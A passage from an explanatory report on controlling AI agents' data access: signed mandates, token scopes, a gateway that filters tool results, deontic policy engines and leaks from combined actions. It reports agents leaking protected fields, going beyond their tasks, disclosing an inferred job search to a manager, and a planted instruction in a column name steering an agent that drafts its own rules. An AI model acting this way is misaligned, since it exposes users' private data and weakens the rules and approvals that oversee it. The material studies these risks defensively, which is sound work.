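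Suppose the assistant pays 700 euros and the traveller complains. A signed mandate would show that the traveller had authorised only 600, and the log would show whether the proxy let the payment through. The signature would also be evidence against a traveller who approved a 580-euro trip and later denied it. Merchants lose money when customers disown purchases, so they have a reason to want these credentials.

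The proof depends on who controls the signing key. Most travellers would press a button and let software sign for them. If the assistant's vendor runs that software, the vendor could sign a mandate the traveller never saw.

A genuine signature authenticates only the grant of permission. As in ODRL, the purpose is only a declared label, which the proxy copies into the log. Racioppi excludes from its scope misuse that satisfies every formal condition, as well as data hidden inside permitted calls. The signatures and the log could all be in order even if the assistant put the passport number in the text of a hotel search, or if the airline received the number properly and then used it for advertising.

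### A better foothold than P3P had

A website could ignore P3P and keep working, but a mail service that stopped checking tokens would soon expose its customers' mail. The service therefore already has an enforcement point and a strong reason to maintain it. Adding the agent's name or a payment limit to the token extends a check that the service makes anyway.

P3P was held back because browsers had few policies to read and sites had few browsers to read theirs. Poppy also avoids this problem, since Meta supplied an agent that looks for the files and Shopify published them for its merchants, in more than 175 countries according to 葉 (2026) in *個人代理協議Poppy 1.0登場 Shopify與銀行巨頭搶先支援AI串接*. Shopify's files are more likely to be accurate than the P3P policy that Yahoo attached to its hosting customers' sites, because they mostly describe how to connect to shops that run on Shopify's own software.

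This advantage covers only the limits that a service wants to enforce, because tokens give services no new reason to accept other limits. An airline benefits from knowing that a customer approved a booking, but it gains nothing from enforcing the customer's budget, and a deadline for deleting the passport number would burden it.

Agents can also bypass scopes. If an airline offers too few scopes for the assistant to finish the booking, the traveller may give it the password, which again lets it do everything the traveller can. The airline would have to detect and block that login for its scopes to limit the assistant, which is the contest Poppy's designers wanted to end.

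## Enforcing a data agreement when an agent calls a tool

A token limits which tools the assistant may call, but not what a tool sends back. If the mail service accepts the token, the model receives the whole message, including any passport number in it. Data space connectors have a similar gap. They control whether a transfer may happen, but leave duties such as removing names to the recipient. Lee and Lee tried to close part of this gap with a filter between an AI agent and its tools. The filter takes its rules from an agreement two companies have already negotiated.

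### From a negotiated duty to a filter

One example is a certificate of origin, a trade document showing which country goods come from. Its ten fields fall into three classes: public facts such as the country, commercial details such as the declared value, and the identities of the exporter, the producer and the consignee, who receives the goods. The agreement, an ODRL policy, lets the data recipient's agent read the first two classes for customs clearance and adds a duty to withhold the identities.

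The same method could keep the traveller's passport number away from the model. Suppose the assistant has a tool that returns the traveller's saved profile:

1. The agreement contains a duty to remove all fields in the class "identity number" before the model receives them.
2. A separate table assigns fields to classes, and puts "passport_number" in that class.
3. A compiler combines the two into an instruction for the profile tool: remove "passport_number" from every result.
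4. The assistant calls the tool, and the result goes first to a gateway, a program between the model and its tools.
5. The gateway removes the number and passes on the rest.

```
Tool returns:    { "name": "A. Martin", "seat": "aisle",
                   "passport_number": "X1234567" }
Model receives:  { "name": "A. Martin", "seat": "aisle" }
```

Steps 3 and 5 don't use a language model, so the same profile always produces the same result. The airline still needs the number, so a separate program would have to copy it from the profile into the booking form.

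A deletion duty similarly compiles to an expiry time on whatever the call produced, so the gateway could stop the assistant from reading a saved copy of the passport number after 24 hours. A duty to keep records compiles to a log entry that the gateway writes before it releases the result.

The policy format of the Catena-X data space had no term for withholding a class of fields from an agent. Lee and Lee added one by inserting 18 lines into existing files and creating two short new files. Two test connectors then negotiated an agreement, and both sides' final copies included the new duty.

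### Rules in the prompt and rules in a filter

Lee and Lee compared the filter with two alternatives. One stated the duty in the model's prompt. The other hid forbidden tools from the agent, which could not help here because the agent had permission to use the tool. In 105 test cases, the tool's result contained at least one protected field:

| Method | Cases in which a protected field reached the model |
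|---|---|
| Duty stated in the prompt | 105 of 105 |
| Forbidden tools hidden | 105 of 105 |
| Compiled filter | 0 of 105 |

No model ran in this test. The first two results follow from the set-up, since a sentence in a prompt cannot change what a tool returns. The third result does test the system, though the test was easy. The compiler had to identify the right fields, and the gateway had to remove them without damaging the others, which it did. With 105 cases, the true failure rate on similar data could still be as high as about 3.5 percent.

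Lee and Lee also wrote 16 harder cases. In some, the protected value was in free text or a scanned attachment, and in others someone could work it out from permitted fields. Their scoring program could detect exposure in only seven of these cases, and the filter let the value through in all seven. This is a serious problem for the trip task because the assistant mostly reads mail, and a filter for "passport_number" doesn't remove the number from an email that says "my passport is X1234567".

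The next test ran nine model configurations behind the gateway. With the duty in the prompt, the protected value reached the model in all 439 counted calls. It appeared in the model's answer in 56 of 219 tasks designed to extract it and in 5 of 220 ordinary tasks. A small open-weight model produced 47 of the 56 extraction leaks, and three configurations never leaked. With the filter on, no answer contained a protected value, and the models still completed 219 of the 220 ordinary tasks. In separate prompt-only tests, 27 of 52 leaks were refusals in which the model quoted the value.

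Two other studies support moving rules out of the prompt. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) tested whether agents put prohibited profile data into tool calls. They did so in 20 of 30 sessions with no stated restriction and in 40 of 90 sessions with one. *NOMOS* (Yu, 2026) compiled companies' written policies into checks on tool calls. The share of state-changing calls that broke a tested rule fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent in a simulated airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent in a simulated shop. But the compiler first had to repair or reject 37 percent of the candidate airline rules. Some of the faulty rules blocked the tool an agent needed to satisfy them.

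### What the prototype included

Lee and Lee built only part of their design:

| Part of the design | Status |
|---|---|
| Filter on tool results | Built, for named fields only |
| New duty in a negotiated agreement | Built and tested with connectors |
| Policy decision before every tool call | Prototype, but outside the connector's own decision point |
| Central registry of field classes | Designed, and modelled in a test |
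| Limit on what a sub-agent may receive | Designed only |
| Control of combined actions | Not addressed |

Checking the agreement before each call added about 20 milliseconds, or one second over a 50-step task. Reusing each decision for five seconds almost eliminated the delay but allowed 99 more requests after the provider had revoked the agreement. A version that never checked the connector's separate list of revoked agreements was still allowing requests after 30 seconds.

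The limit on sub-agents would let the data's owner specify which fields a sub-agent may obtain, for what purpose, and how many times agents may re-delegate the work. ODRL has no suitable term for this. If the traveller set the limit to "dates only", the decision point would refuse a sub-agent's request for the city. But as Lee and Lee acknowledge, it would not stop the assistant from writing the city in a message to the sub-agent. Preventing that would require a second filter, on messages between agents.

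### Agents that draft their own rules

Small exporters have data in many different formats, so Lee and Lee propose that an agent on the exporter's side read a database, match its columns to shared terms, and draft the policy. This creates what they call the authorship hazard, in which an agent may write the rules meant to restrict it. Even if the drafting agent and the restricted agent are different programs, a company that wants the data could plant an instruction in a column name. If the drafting agent followed it, the company would have influenced the policy that governs its own agents.

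Their solution lets agents draft policies but never publish them. A person must approve the exact draft before it can be published, and each approval can be used only once. An agent therefore cannot change the rules directly, but it can still persuade a person to approve a bad change.

Lee and Lee tested 90 edits to the certificate agreement to find out how easy such changes are to miss. They preregistered the test, fixing its methods before running it. For each edit, software compared the decisions on 344,512 possible requests before and after the change. Of the 90 edits, 75 changed what the policy allowed or weakened a duty.

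Six of those 75 left the policy's text unchanged and only moved an identity field into a less sensitive class. For example, if someone reclassifies the consignee as a public fact, the rule to withhold identities still applies, but it covers two fields instead of three. Each such move to the public class allowed 80 requests that the policy had denied. In the trip task, relabelling the passport number as a "booking reference" would have the same effect.

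A checker that read only the policy text missed all six harmful edits that left the text unchanged. A second version caught them by sending every reclassification to a person. The other 69 harmful edits changed the text, but both versions missed 33 of them when they applied their rules literally. For instance, one rule covered deleting a prohibition but not narrowing it. A broader reading of the rules caught all 69 but also flagged the 15 edits that had no effect. Lee and Lee designed the edits to test for gaps, so these numbers do not measure how often agents would make such changes.

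Lee and Lee estimate that a central team reviewing flagged drafts would need one approver for every 20 to 138 companies, assuming that each approver can handle 20 drafts per review period. The range mainly reflects how often companies submit drafts, from once per period to once every five periods. At the lowest submission rate, a data space with 5,000 companies would need 37 to 50 approvers. New companies' first policies would always need human review, and the estimate assumes that 71 percent of later changes would too. That share comes from an earlier test set that consisted mostly of attacks, so it could be much lower in practice.

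The estimate covers the approvers' workload, not whether they would notice a bad draft. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they would. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. One group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The share of overreach they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed each action separately. The rule-setting group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. Trained approvers might do better, but the traveller's own rule about asking before paying depends on ordinary users like these.

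*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the authorship problem differently. A separate model writes the policy for each task before the agent starts work, and it reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation. A hostile email therefore cannot influence the policy. On one benchmark, the policies ruled out 93 to 95 percent of attacks even if the attacker fully controlled the agent. They ruled out 62 to 85 percent on a benchmark of longer tasks. However, no person reviews these policies, and a vague request produces a broad one. The method would also not suit Lee and Lee's drafting agent, which has to read the exporter's data to classify it.

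*ActGov* (2026) combines a model that proposes rules with formal checks and an administrator's review. Human review of model-generated policies is still mostly a research idea. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found it in four papers, but in none of the production systems it examined.

### Obligations that AgenticRei tracks

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) revives Rei, an older deontic policy language, meaning one that describes what someone may, must or must not do. Rei also has dispensations, which release someone from an obligation. The paper's system, AgenticRei, converts each tool call or message to another agent into a statement of who wants to do what to which resource. A logic engine outside the model then permits or refuses the action, and it refuses any action that no rule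 permits.

In one example, an agent may install software on a company's server, but the company's security chief must then be notified. AgenticRei records that obligation with a deadline before it returns the result of the installation, and alerts someone if the deadline passes. AgenticRei would suit the passport rule better than ODRL, whose specification treats a duty as a precondition, because it could let the assistant read the number and then start a 24-hour deadline for deleting it.

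It cannot make the assistant delete the number, though. It adds the text of the obligation to the tool's result and leaves the agent to act on it. Joshi and colleagues plan to accept signed receipts as proof, such as a confirmation from the security chief's system that the notification arrived. Deletion is harder to prove this way because the receipt would probably come from the company that might have kept a copy.

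In the reported tests, the prototype reached each decision in under 10 milliseconds on a single machine, which is fast enough to check every tool call. Joshi and colleagues did not test how often agents fulfil their obligations, and the prototype only simulates credential checks.

AgenticRei can also apply one rule to a data type and all its subtypes. A ban on reading protected health information covers genetic test results once someone lists them as a subtype. Joshi and colleagues present this as an advantage, writing that "extending the domain ontology *is* the policy update". Lee and Lee cite the same idea as a risk, since anyone who can edit the list of types can change what the policy covers without editing it.

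### Seven requirements for agent authorization

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and proposed seven requirements for controlling what agents do. They rated how well ten kinds of mechanism, including OAuth, provenance records and sandboxes, meet each one. The last column shows the best rating that any of the ten received:

| Requirement | In the trip task | Best rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | The airline can trace the booking to the traveller | Substantial |
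| Explicit delegation | The grant states the task, limits and recipients | Substantial |
| Narrowing at each step | A sub-agent never gets more authority than the assistant | Complete |
| Limits on combined actions | Permitted calls cannot add up to a forbidden result | Partial |
| Validity over time | Cancelling the trip stops pending payments | Substantial |
| Enforcement at each call | A component outside the model can block the call | Complete |
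| Tamper-resistant records | Nobody can secretly rewrite the log | Substantial |

A mechanism is "complete" only within its own scope. A sandbox can fully control which files and networks a program reaches, but it cannot check whether the traveller authorised a particular email.

The limit on combined actions has the least support. Eight of the ten kinds of mechanism don't support it at all, and the other two, provenance records and rules on where information may flow, were rated only partial. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits the total use of information according to the original task. In their example, an agent buys an $847 flight to Tokyo, and they consider the risk from combined actions low because there is only one payment. Adding a hotel or a second sub-agent would raise that risk.

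### When every call is allowed but the sum is not

Suppose the traveller relaxes the rule about sub-agents. One may receive the dates to check for strikes, and another may receive the city to look up the weather. But no outside company may learn both, since it would then know where the traveller will be and when. The traveller doesn't know that the same company runs both sub-agents.

| Tool call | Data sent | Check on this call alone | What the company now has |
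|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the first sub-agent about strikes | Dates | Allowed | Dates |
| Ask the second sub-agent about the weather | City | Allowed | Dates and city |

Each message contains only what its recipient may have, so a filter that checks one call at a time allows both. To apply the traveller's rule, the filter has to remember what each company has already received:

```
total(company) = already_sent(company) ∪ data_in(message)

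allow only if total(company) does not include both city and dates
```

This check would refuse the second call, but only if someone had specified in the filter that one company runs both sub-agents. If they belonged to different companies, it would correctly allow both messages, and the companies could still combine their records later. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls such cases compositional privacy harm, in which each step is lawful, the harm depends on all of them, and together they move information out of the setting where the person shared it. It describes the hard cases as those in which no single company ever has all the pieces at once.

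In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) tested a system that records what an agent has read. In one case, an agent reads a document meant for partners and a confidential report, then emails a summary of both to a partner. Each of five models broke the company's policy in at least 54 of 60 risky cases of various kinds. The models had no information about which documents were confidential, so these violations were not disobedience. Wu and Gong's system had that information and made the right decision 93 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a filter that checked only content. Like Kelbert and Pretschner's software, it treats every outgoing message as possibly containing anything the agent has read, so it can block harmless messages.

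Spending limits are also harder to enforce when a person has to approve a payment, because the total can change before they answer. Suppose the assistant has spent 400 euros on a flight and asks the traveller to approve a hotel for 180. While the traveller is deciding, the assistant buys a train ticket for 40 euros under an earlier approval. The traveller then approves the hotel, and the total reaches 620 euros instead of 580. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) calls this a stale approval. The software can either reserve the 180 euros while it waits or check the total again before paying. Peng and Wu's prototype prevented such errors in scripted tests, but it relies on the payment service to keep the spending record accurate.

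A running total can track money and named pieces of data, but not conclusions a model draws by itself. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that prepares an expense report. It finds a restaurant charge in a bank statement, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card identifying the guest as a competitor's recruiter, and a search about non-compete agreements. It then tells the user's manager that the user may be looking for a new job.

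Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 artificial tasks with this kind of trap. Six agents completed 98 percent of them on average and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 89 percent. Warnings in the prompt helped only slightly. A list of forbidden combinations would not have blocked the expense report either, because "looking for a job" was not a field in any of the four tools. Withholding the search history and the guest's employer from the model would probably have prevented the leak, but someone would have had to realise beforehand that an expense report could reveal a job search.
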